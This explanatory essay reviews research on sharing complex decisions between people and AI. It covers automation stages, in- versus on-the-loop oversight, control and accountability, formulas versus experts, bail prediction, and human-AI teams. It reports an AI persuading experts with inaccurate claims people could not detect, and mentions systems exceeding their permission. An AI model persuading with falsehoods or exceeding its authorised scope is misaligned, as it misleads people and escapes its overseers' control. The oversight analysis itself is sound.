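# Human and Machine Judgement in Complex Decisions: How AI Autonomy Affects Human Control and Accountability

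## What a decision consists of and what it means to control it

Researchers in psychology, engineering, law and philosophy study how people and automated systems share the work of making complex decisions, and how that sharing affects people's power to control the result and their duty to answer for it. Before current artificial intelligence (AI), researchers had spent decades studying the people who supervise automatic equipment in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) connects today's questions about AI to that work. Software now has a part in decisions about parole, credit, medical scans and welfare payments, and some of it acts over many steps without anyone approving each one. A common worry is that people lose control as these systems do more on their own, and that it then becomes harder to hold anyone to account. The terms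 needed to test that worry are easiest to define using an ordinary decision.

### One decision, taken apart

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) processes millions of disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). Each claim starts with gathering facts from medical records, work history and the claimant's own account. The SSA reviews the non-medical side of the application and a state agency handles the medical side, according to *Disability Determination*, a guide from SAMHSA, the federal mental health agency. Officials then have to predict whether the condition will last and whether the person could hold down a job.

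They also have to weigh conflicting aims. The agency wants to pay everyone who qualifies, refuse everyone who does not, treat like cases alike, and finish before the claimant runs out of money. More thorough checking improves accuracy but makes people wait longer. In most states, a disability examiner working with a medical or psychological expert makes the first choice to grant or refuse. Somebody then acts on that choice by starting the payments or sending the refusal. A claimant who disagrees can ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing, and then a review by the agency's Appeals Council. *Testimony of Marianna Lacanfora, Acting Deputy Commissioner* sets out these four levels, counting the initial decision as the first.

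Appeals are an important part of a decision because the first answer is often provisional. *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to January 2026*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, covers the country's main disability benefit. Over five years, 27% of the reconsiderations that the department completed changed the award. Of the appeals that claimants lodged against initial decisions, 20% ended with the department changing its decision in the claimant's favour before a tribunal heard the case. Claimants may bring new evidence at these later stages, so a reversal does not prove that the first official was careless.

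A multifaceted decision combines factual prediction, several competing aims and incomplete information, so no single score settles it. The benefit decision is multifaceted, but some of its parts are not. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* describes software for a different British benefit that matches the condition a claimant enters to the closest entry in a central list. The tool reportedly predicts correctly 87% of the time, and this rate is meaningful because a person can check whether a match is right. No such rate could settle whether to pay the claimant, because someone would first have to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful payment, which is a judgement about aims.

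The parts of a decision can also be divided between people, with no machine involved. GB News' *DWP launches PIP change trial* describes a British pilot in which health professionals still interview Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claimants and collect the evidence, but case managers at the Department for Work and Pensions now award the points that determine eligibility. The pilot began with about 1% of assessments in March 2026, according to a minister's answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). The whistleblower who disclosed the details objected that assessing complex and fluctuating conditions requires clinical insight and having met the claimant. This is one insider's opinion, and the department has not yet evaluated the trial. But the objection applies to any divided decision, including one divided between a person and a machine, because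 whoever makes the choice may lack information that was available to whoever gathered the facts.

### Four stages that a machine can take over

The standard way to describe such a division comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model has four stages:

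- Acquiring information, such as pulling the medical records that bear on a claim.
- Analysing it, such as estimating how likely the claim is to succeed.
- Selecting a decision, here to grant or to refuse.
- Carrying it out, by paying or by sending the letter.

Each stage of a decision can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a system that assists executive coaches. REsCUE records a client's body language and flags unusual moments without any help from the coach, which puts it at level 10 of 10 for acquiring and analysing information. The coach then works out what the flagged moment means and whether to ask another question, so the system is at level 1 for both selecting an action and carrying it out. A cockpit alarm that calls out "pull up!" automates more of the choice because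 it proposes one action, but the pilot still has to fly the aircraft.

Benefit agencies have automated unevenly too. The SSA's IMAGEN software turns the clinical text in health records into a form that helps human adjudicators find the relevant passages, according to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*. The SSA uses it because medical records are growing more complex while staff remain scarce, according to TMF's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, a page from a US government technology fund. A second SSA tool, listed in the agency's inventory of AI systems (Social Security Administration, 2024), uses past applications to predict which new claims are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that staff can deal with those early. The British matching tool automates a piece of analysis and one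 small action, registering the claim, before a human agent takes it up, so the headline overstates its role by saying that it "makes decisions".

The stages do not exactly match the parts of a real decision. Weighing aims and choosing both fall under "selecting", although a person could weigh the aims once, in a policy, and leave a machine to apply it thousands of times. None of the stages covers appeals. Analysis can also be hard to separate from choice. For example, a model that only ranks claims does not formally grant any of them, but it influences who gets paid first.

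Even so, the stage at which a machine takes over seems to matter. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), a review of this research, reports more benefits, fewer problems and greater acceptance when machines gather information, analyse it or carry out an action than when they make the decision. The studies it cites for this date from 2014 to 2019, before today's AI agents, and the review presents the finding as a basic principle that other features of the task can modify. It is still reasonable to start from the presumption that handing over the decision itself calls for more care than handing over the other stages.

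### Autonomy and intelligence

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Intelligence is a different property, and *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) defines it as "the capacity to realize complex goals". People often confuse the two because the products that companies advertise are becoming both more autonomous and more intelligent.

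A very simple system can have a great deal of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. Government offices have used unsupervised rules for real cases. In an answer to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the British benefits department stated that it automated decisions in some services without using AI. Automation without much intelligence can also operate at great scale. According to a minister's figures in Counsel's *Good decision making*, the department's automated processes had handled 44.46 million claims, though "handled" covers far more than deciding.

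A very capable model can also have little autonomy, if it must consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares such a model to an employee who can do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. The framework rates each system separately on what it can do and what the company allows it to do. One example is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. This agent did data engineering, and it scored high on ability but received a lower level of permission. However, one of the framework's tables limits the weakest systems to the lowest level of permission, while the text allows that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope. The example of the calculator program supports the position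 in the text.

Most attempts to assess an agent's autonomy rely on tests of how well it performs, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such tests. A high score suggests that a system could work alone, but it does not show whether anyone lets it or how often it stops to ask. Feng and colleagues describe autonomy in terms of what developers design an agent to do, and Zheng and colleagues in terms of what an organisation authorises. Neither account covers a system that goes beyond its permission, so such cases have to count as failures of control.

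### Oversight, and where the person stands

Human oversight means the arrangements people use to monitor, correct, overrule or stop an automated system. Gaube and colleagues propose defining it as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. In their definition, it may be spread over several people, such as a radiologist who corrects one report and a senior colleague who audits many. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a stricter test than whether a person was present.

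Writers usually describe the overseer's position with the metaphor of a loop. The phrase "human in the loop" has a confused history, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises force; and machine learning, where the person supplies training data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) resolve the confusion by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision would be made, and on the loop if the decision would go ahead but they could have prevented or changed it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

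Suppose software drafts a refusal letter. If the letter goes out only after a caseworker clicks "approve", the caseworker is in the loop. If it goes out at midnight unless the caseworker stops it, the caseworker is on the loop. Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind. The example supports their view, because if the caseworker does nothing, the letter is held in the first case and sent in the second. Older scales of automation treat the change as a small step, from a computer that acts when a person approves to one that gives the person a limited time to veto.

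A person is out of the loop when the decision takes effect before anyone could act on it. Emergency braking in a car, for example, happens too fast for the driver to correct. People may still set the brake's sensitivity beforehand or study the records afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop", meaning that people set objectives and review overall performance, while Baum and Laux count it as a delayed or anticipatory way of being on the loop. Whichever term is used, nobody can step in before the individual decision takes effect, though a right to complain later may repair the damage. For example, British claimants who receive an automated benefit decision can ask for a human to review it, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025).

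One person can hold several of these positions at once. An examiner who must sign every award is in the loop for awards, but may have no say in the order in which a model queues the claims. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

A person can have a position in a decision process without controlling the decision. A required click is still a gate when the person clicks without reading, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer at all. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough power to change it in order to intervene. Control is effective when the person has both in time to affect the result. The least demanding form of control is taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits. It is harder to find errors in a system that appears to be working, and harder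 still to override the system (replace its decision with another) only when it is wrong.

### Having control and having to answer for it

Control concerns what a person can do about a decision. Three other terms concern what others may say or do to that person, and people use them interchangeably in everyday speech. A single case of a wrongly refused benefit shows how all four differ.

A caseworker has control over the refusal of a claim if she can see that it is wrong and stop the letter. A person is morally responsible for past conduct if they deserve blame or credit for it, as a caseworker would if she knew that a medical report was missing and refused the claim anyway. Someone is accountable if they must explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The head of the agency is accountable when she must defend a run of wrongful refusals before a committee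 that can censure her, even if she never opened any of the files. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The agency is liable if the law obliges it to pay the claimant damages, whether or not any employee deserves blame.

"Responsible" also has a forward-looking sense, the duty to take care of something before anything goes wrong. Organisations assign this duty in job descriptions, and they can assign it to someone who lacks the means to fulfil it. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most critical failure of badly designed oversight: people are responsible for preventing harm without being able to prevent it, and everyone else gets an illusion of control.

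### The claim as a chain

The worry about autonomy combines two claims. The first is that more autonomy leads to less effective control, and the second is that less control makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Either could be true without the other.

Zheng and colleagues write that as a company allows its agents more autonomy, human control becomes less direct, actions become harder to reverse and failures become harder to contain. This is part of how they describe their levels of autonomy, and they did not measure it. Control becomes less direct almost by definition once nobody approves each step, but it does not necessarily become less effective. A caseworker who approves two hundred letters without reading them has very direct control and hardly any effect.

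Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a stronger argument, based on the structure of the task. They imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews every action, she loses the benefit of delegating. If she looks only at overall patterns, she sees some harms after they have happened. Their remedy is to decide, before the agent starts, its rules, its limits and when it should refer matters back to her, and to revise these after each round. The thought experiment doesn't show whether people can do that well, which is an empirical question.

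In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the trade-off between automation and human control. He calls the familiar ten-level scale from human control to computer autonomy "mind-limiting", and argues that designers can increase automation while also giving people more power. But automation in his sense includes systems that leave every choice with the person, as REsCUE does. For systems that select and act without approval, his argument shows at most that designers can avoid a loss of control. It is still a good reason to demand evidence that greater autonomy reduces human control.

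Someone may also be accountable for a decision without controlling it at the moment it is made. Scholars have argued that accountability for the actions of autonomous AI becomes harder to trace, a concern that Feng and colleagues repeat. Yet at the highest level of permission in the ExxonMobil scheme, where agents act without human intervention, the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. Baum and colleagues likewise hold that the person who sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Both proposals still rely on some control, since someone must have had a real choice beforehand about what to delegate and on what terms.

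Each link needs its own evidence. The first needs evidence about performance, namely whether people still catch errors, keep the skills to judge the work, and manage to stop a system in time. The second needs evidence about institutions, such as whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, who has to explain it, and who pays. Even if reviewers in an experiment miss a machine's mistakes, a court may still be able to find a defendant, and a successful lawsuit does not show that anybody could have prevented the harm.

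## What people and machines each judge better

Keeping a person in charge of a decision makes it more accurate only if that person can judge some part of it better than the machine. If a caseworker predicts worse than the software, her corrections will add errors on average. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical prediction since the 1950s, and tests of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 have changed some of the conclusions.

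### An argument from how brains and computers work

Korteling and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper for professionals who would have to work alongside AI, such as those in military and policy teams. They define intelligence as the capacity to realise complex goals. Because this definition does not mention brains or human-like thought, they start by treating human intelligence as one of many possible forms, not the standard for the others. They complain that people keep redefining "real" intelligence as whatever machines cannot yet do.

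Human working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has a capacity of roughly 10 to 50 bits per second. People cannot do two tasks at once if both need deliberation, and they forget knowledge faster than physical skills. They also have biases, which distort judgement in much the same way across many situations. Researchers have described more than 200. For example, an examiner who sees an earlier refusal before reading the medical evidence may stay too close to that decision (anchoring bias) and then notice mainly the evidence that supports it (confirmation bias).

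Korteling and colleagues trace these limits to evolution. Brains adapted to perception, movement and survival over more than a billion years, whereas abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old and uses the same neural mechanisms. One of these, lateral inhibition, magnifies differences between nerve signals. This helps an animal see edges, but it could distort a calculation in which every item must keep its proper weight. The group thinks biases are built in, so it doubts that awareness courses can remove them. The evolutionary explanation relies heavily on the group's own earlier papers, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that biases exist. However, the rest of the argument depends only on the biases existing.

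The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Korteling and colleagues explain it by separating a task's difficulty for people from its computational complexity, which is the number of elementary calculations it takes. Most people find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, but recognising the friend takes far more computation. People do not notice this computation because their brains do it without conscious effort. A machine's success at a task people find hard is therefore poor evidence that it can do a task they find easy.

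Brains and computers also differ physically. Nerve signals travel at most 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at almost the speed of light. Engineers can copy a skill from one AI system to all similar systems, but each person has to learn it individually. Computers can exchange data directly, whereas people have to use speech and gesture. Engineers can also add memory or processing power to a computer when a task requires it. The brain's great advantage is its low energy use. It uses less energy than a light bulb, while a supercomputer of comparable performance uses enough to power a village.

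Korteling and colleagues therefore propose a division of labour. Machines should gather, select and combine large amounts of data, because they do it quickly and consistently and do not suffer from stress. People should deal with unforeseen events, social interaction and open, ill-defined problems. They should also interpret human language, which requires a very broad frame of reference, and keep enough skill to take over if the machine fails. For the near future, the paper recommends many connected systems, each built for a specific task, over a single general one. It also recommends pairing people with machines whose weaknesses differ from theirs, rather than with machines that share human biases.

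Their view of trust depends on the same account of the brain. Deep learning systems, which find patterns in large amounts of data, do not give reasons that a person can follow. People give reasons but have little insight into how they reached a conclusion, and a wrong thought feels no different from a right one. Korteling and colleagues therefore ask whether an honest black box deserves more trust than "a confabulating one", a person who makes up a plausible reason afterwards. They would trust an AI system as passengers trust an aircraft, because engineers have verified that it meets its specification and validated that it achieves its purpose.

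This is a good argument when someone can check the results, as with the British tool that matches a claimant's condition to a list. It is weaker when people disagree about what counts as a good result. Reasons also have uses besides showing that a system is accurate. A claimant who wants to appeal needs to know what to dispute, and she can't learn that from the system's average success rate.

Finally, Korteling and colleagues propose training in "Intelligence Awareness". Staff would learn how complex a task is for a computer, how machine biases differ from human ones, and how to avoid treating software as if it had feelings. They would practise deciding when to leave a choice to the system, preferably in simulations and games that teachers could update as the technology changed. This is consistent with the researchers' doubts about courses on bias, because the training would teach people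 when to rely on a machine rather than try to cure their biases. But the paper offers only a framework for a curriculum and reports no trial.

### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining evidence. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts of a case and forms an overall judgement. In the statistical method, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after parole. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them.

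Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula could be very crude. A linear model gives each case a score:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is a fact about the case, such as a test result, converted to a common scale, and each w is that fact's weight. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes also tried giving every fact the same weight. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of three facts about each applicant had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings.

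Equal weights work partly because a formula, unlike a person, treats the same facts alike every time. If each fact points in a known direction, moderate changes to the weights also change the ranking of cases very little. The formula still depends on people to know which facts matter and which way they point. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the facts. *Psychological AI* (2023) describes a recent, similar method for predicting whether defendants will turn up in court. It selects a few informative facts, fits a statistical model and then rounds the weights, giving up precision to predict better.

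*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, is the best-known summary of this research and combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, leaving about half with no large difference. The gap remained even for more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. The interview finding counts against the view of the whistleblower in the British benefits pilot, who thought an assessor needed to have met the claimant. But an interview may still bring out facts that a formula could use.

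Overall accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. Results from one profession also may not hold in another.

Not every algorithm clearly beats untrained people, either. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted who would commit another crime within two years and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The 2020 paper also reports a replication with nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each case whether they were right. Judges seldom get immediate feedback either, so the version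 without feedback is closer to their situation.

### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a machine-learning model, using records of more than half a million defendants in New York City. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%.

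Researchers can see whether a defendant offended or missed court only if a judge released him. When a model would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows how that person would have behaved. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the records. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective-labels problem, in which the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that people want to improve. Benefit agencies have the same problem, because a wrongly refused claimant who never appeals looks the same in the records as one refused correctly.

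Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to avoid part of the problem. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail, riskiest first, until the overall jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They did not have to guess how these defendants would behave, because everyone the model chose had actually been released and their later behaviour was on record.

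The study found that the stricter judges took their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing the riskiest people first. Selecting by predicted risk could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing 48.2% as many people, or achieved a 75.8% larger reduction at the same jailing rate.

The effect of replacing judges completely with the model is harder to estimate, because the model would release some defendants whom judges jailed, and nobody observed what they would have done if released. The published simulation shows crime falling by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing falling by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. The researchers also calculated a worst case that assumes every jailed defendant would have offended. The gains are simulated, and no court had put the policy into practice.

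Evidence from a real court is less favourable to machines. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score. The score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce language) made the classifications worse. This result and that of Kleinberg and colleagues could both be right, because the trial evaluated one particular score, whereas they simulated a model built on a very large set of local records. Such a model may beat judges even if some of the tools in use do not.

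The comparison a study makes also matters. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, separates studies that compare AI with people from studies of what judges do when AI advises them, and concludes that such advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One reason may be how judges use their discretion. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

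### What has changed since 2021

The research on formulas supports Korteling and colleagues' view of which tasks suit machines. Their view of which tasks suit humans is now less well supported, particularly the claim that machines have difficulty with language. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can compete in full policy debates, whereas IBM's earlier Project Debater used shortened formats for lay audiences. Expert debate coaches preferred the new system's arguments and evidence, though this comparison comes from the system's developers.

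A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against people who persuade others for a living or for sport. It included four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The team is based largely at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

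Ordinary participants who tried to persuade others moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, after choosing the topics themselves and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

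AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, debaters they had coached matched it exactly. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how far opinion moved. So the advantage came from a strength that Korteling and colleagues had already credited to machines. But AI also matched coached champion debaters at their own pace, so the claim that machines handle language poorly no longer fits.

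Persuading people is different from judging well, since inaccurate statements persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A caseworker who discusses a claim with such a system could become convinced of something false. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to colleagues who know each other or talk face to face.

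Results are more mixed for ill-structured work. AI agents already beat experts on some hard technical tasks with a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Software can score every attempt at these tasks, so an agent can try many things and keep what works.

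Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do without such a score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model meets data that differ from the data it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. For each question they had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as if they were conference submissions.

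The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, handle logistics, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The engineering went better than most of the project's collaborators had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

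The agents began with ideas similar to those of the original researchers, but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Another tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

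Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew a machine had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating the test on one paper with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures, and the team plans further tests with newer models. For now, a narrower version of the 2021 view of ill-defined tasks still holds. Agents can do much of the work, but those tested were poor at judging whether they had answered the question and when to start again.

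The recommendation to rely on many narrow systems is also outdated. In this experiment, one general model did the reading, programming and writing, though it delegated work to copies of itself and used outside tools.

### Differences that remain

Machine performance is still uneven in ways that people find hard to predict. The agents that repaired faulty computing environments also ignored a nine-page limit, for which the conference could have rejected both papers without review. Moravec's paradox explains why this is surprising, because people judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* (2025) notes that recent models have begun to overcome the paradox, but machines still have significant trouble with tasks people do instinctively. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a system that does the difficult part of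 a case well will also get the simple part right.

Copies of a model tend to make the same errors. If three caseworkers each miss one error in ten, independently of each other, all three will miss the same error only once in a thousand cases. If a model also misses one in ten, three copies that give the same answer to the same file will all miss it once in ten cases. Real caseworkers fall somewhere in between, because they share training and many of the same biases. Using two different models may not help as much as expected, since both models in the research experiment failed in similar ways. But engineers who find a fault in a model can correct it in every copy at once, which nobody can do with a thousand caseworkers.

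Unfamiliar conditions are a problem for any method that learns from past cases. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. People can use a fact like this even if it has never come up before. But they also tend to see exceptions where there are none, and the bail judges who did worse when they overrode the algorithm may have made this mistake. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), people and a model made forecasts under great uncertainty and performed about equally well, so the usual advantage of formulas may shrink when the past is a poor guide.

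A model predicts what its data record, which may be only a proxy for what people care about. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but their records show arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that adding more data can make such a model worse at its real purpose. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another with the same amount of crime, adding the defendant's address will improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime. A model that learns from past benefit awards likewise predicts what examiners granted, including their mistakes. People use proxies too, but they can question whether a record reflects what they care about. A model's accuracy score won't reveal the problem, because it measures only how well the model predicts the proxy.

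### Why choosing between aims is not a prediction

Suppose that a person and a machine agree that a claimant has a 30% chance of being entitled to a benefit. They can still disagree about whether to pay. Let p be the probability that the claimant is entitled, a the harm of refusing someone who is entitled, and b the harm of paying someone who is not. Refusing then has an expected harm of p × a, and paying has an expected harm of (1 − p) × b. Paying does less harm when

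p > b / (a + b)

If a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, the agency should pay only when the claimant is more than 50% likely to be entitled, so this claimant gets nothing. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20% and the agency should pay. Better data could improve the estimate of that likelihood, but no later event will show whether four to one was the right ratio.

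The bail study involves the same kind of choice. Its two headline figures describe different policies, one using the model to reduce crime and the other using it to reduce jailing, and someone still has to choose between them. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may also care about violent crime in particular or about racial inequity, so a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different aim.

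A machine might instead predict how people would weigh the aims, and researchers could test its predictions against what people choose. This would be useful, but someone would first have to decide whose opinions count and whether a majority should settle the matter. The way researchers ask also affects the answer. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) found that people label the same item differently depending on whether they are asked if it has certain features or if it breaks a rule. Models trained on the first kind of label then judged violations differently from models trained on the second.

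There is no agreed record of correct answers to moral questions, so a system's moral judgements cannot be validated in the way Korteling and colleagues recommend as the basis for trust. This is a problem even if moral questions do have correct answers, as some philosophers believe, and people or machines could in principle be better at finding them. Machines can still help by applying chosen weights consistently and by showing what each choice would lead to.

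The table sets out the evidence for each part of a decision.

| Part of the decision | Comparative evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which facts matter | Dawes thought people good at this. Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues proposed sensible hypotheses but tested them on badly chosen data. | 1979; 2026 |
| Gathering information | Agents' literature reviews impressed the original authors, but their papers cited fewer sources (36 against 69, and 16 against 52), according to Kirgis and colleagues. | 2026 |
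| Predicting an outcome | Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average across the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues combined. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated large gains over judges, but Ben-Michael found that a risk score and a language model did worse than judges. | 2000; 2018; 2024 |
| Weighing the aims | No accuracy test can settle which weights are right. | – |
| Making exceptions in single cases | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, as Angelova and colleagues found. | 2023 |
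| Carrying out the work | Agents did all the engineering for two research projects unaided, according to Kirgis and colleagues. | 2026 |
| Arguing for a conclusion | AI persuaded better than elite debaters and canvassers, and tied with coached debaters at human speed and length, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. | 2026 |
| Reviewing the result | AI reviewers found many of the flaws that experts found but gave serious and minor ones similar weight, according to Kirgis and colleagues. | 2026 |

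## When a person and a machine together decide better than either alone

Because people and machines have different strengths, a pair could do better than either alone. Researchers test this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some ask only whether the person does better with the machine's help than without it, which they call augmentation. Others look for complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone.

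A person working with a machine can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and people who saw the system's predictions 69%. A company that compared only its staff with and without the tool would see a gain of 14 percentage points, and might never learn that the tool was more accurate alone.

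When law or ethics rules out full automation, the pair only has to decide better than the person alone. Otherwise it must also decide better than the machine alone. To find out whether it does, an organisation must measure how well the person, the machine and the pair each perform. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

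### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, machines alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. It puts accuracy, error rates and quality scores on a common scale.

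On average, pairs of a person and a machine did better than the person alone but slightly worse than the better party alone. Compared with the better party, the pairs had an average g of -0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.39 to -0.07. If results follow a bell curve, the average pair would stand at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results instead of the 50th. Compared with the person alone, g was 0.64, which would put the average pair at about the 74th percentile of the person's results.

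The pairs' performance differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs did worse than the better of the person or machine alone (g = -0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better (g = 0.19), but this estimate rested on only 34 effect sizes and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

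Which party was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the machine, the pair outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine alone (g = -0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final choice after seeing the machine's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine or themselves.

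The researchers who ran the hotel-review experiment also asked people from the same pool to identify birds in photographs. The interface was the same and the AI system was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and people working with it reached 90%. This is an example of complementarity. Since the AI was no more accurate than before, people's own skill at the task is the most likely reason the results differed, though with only two tasks to compare, other explanations are possible.

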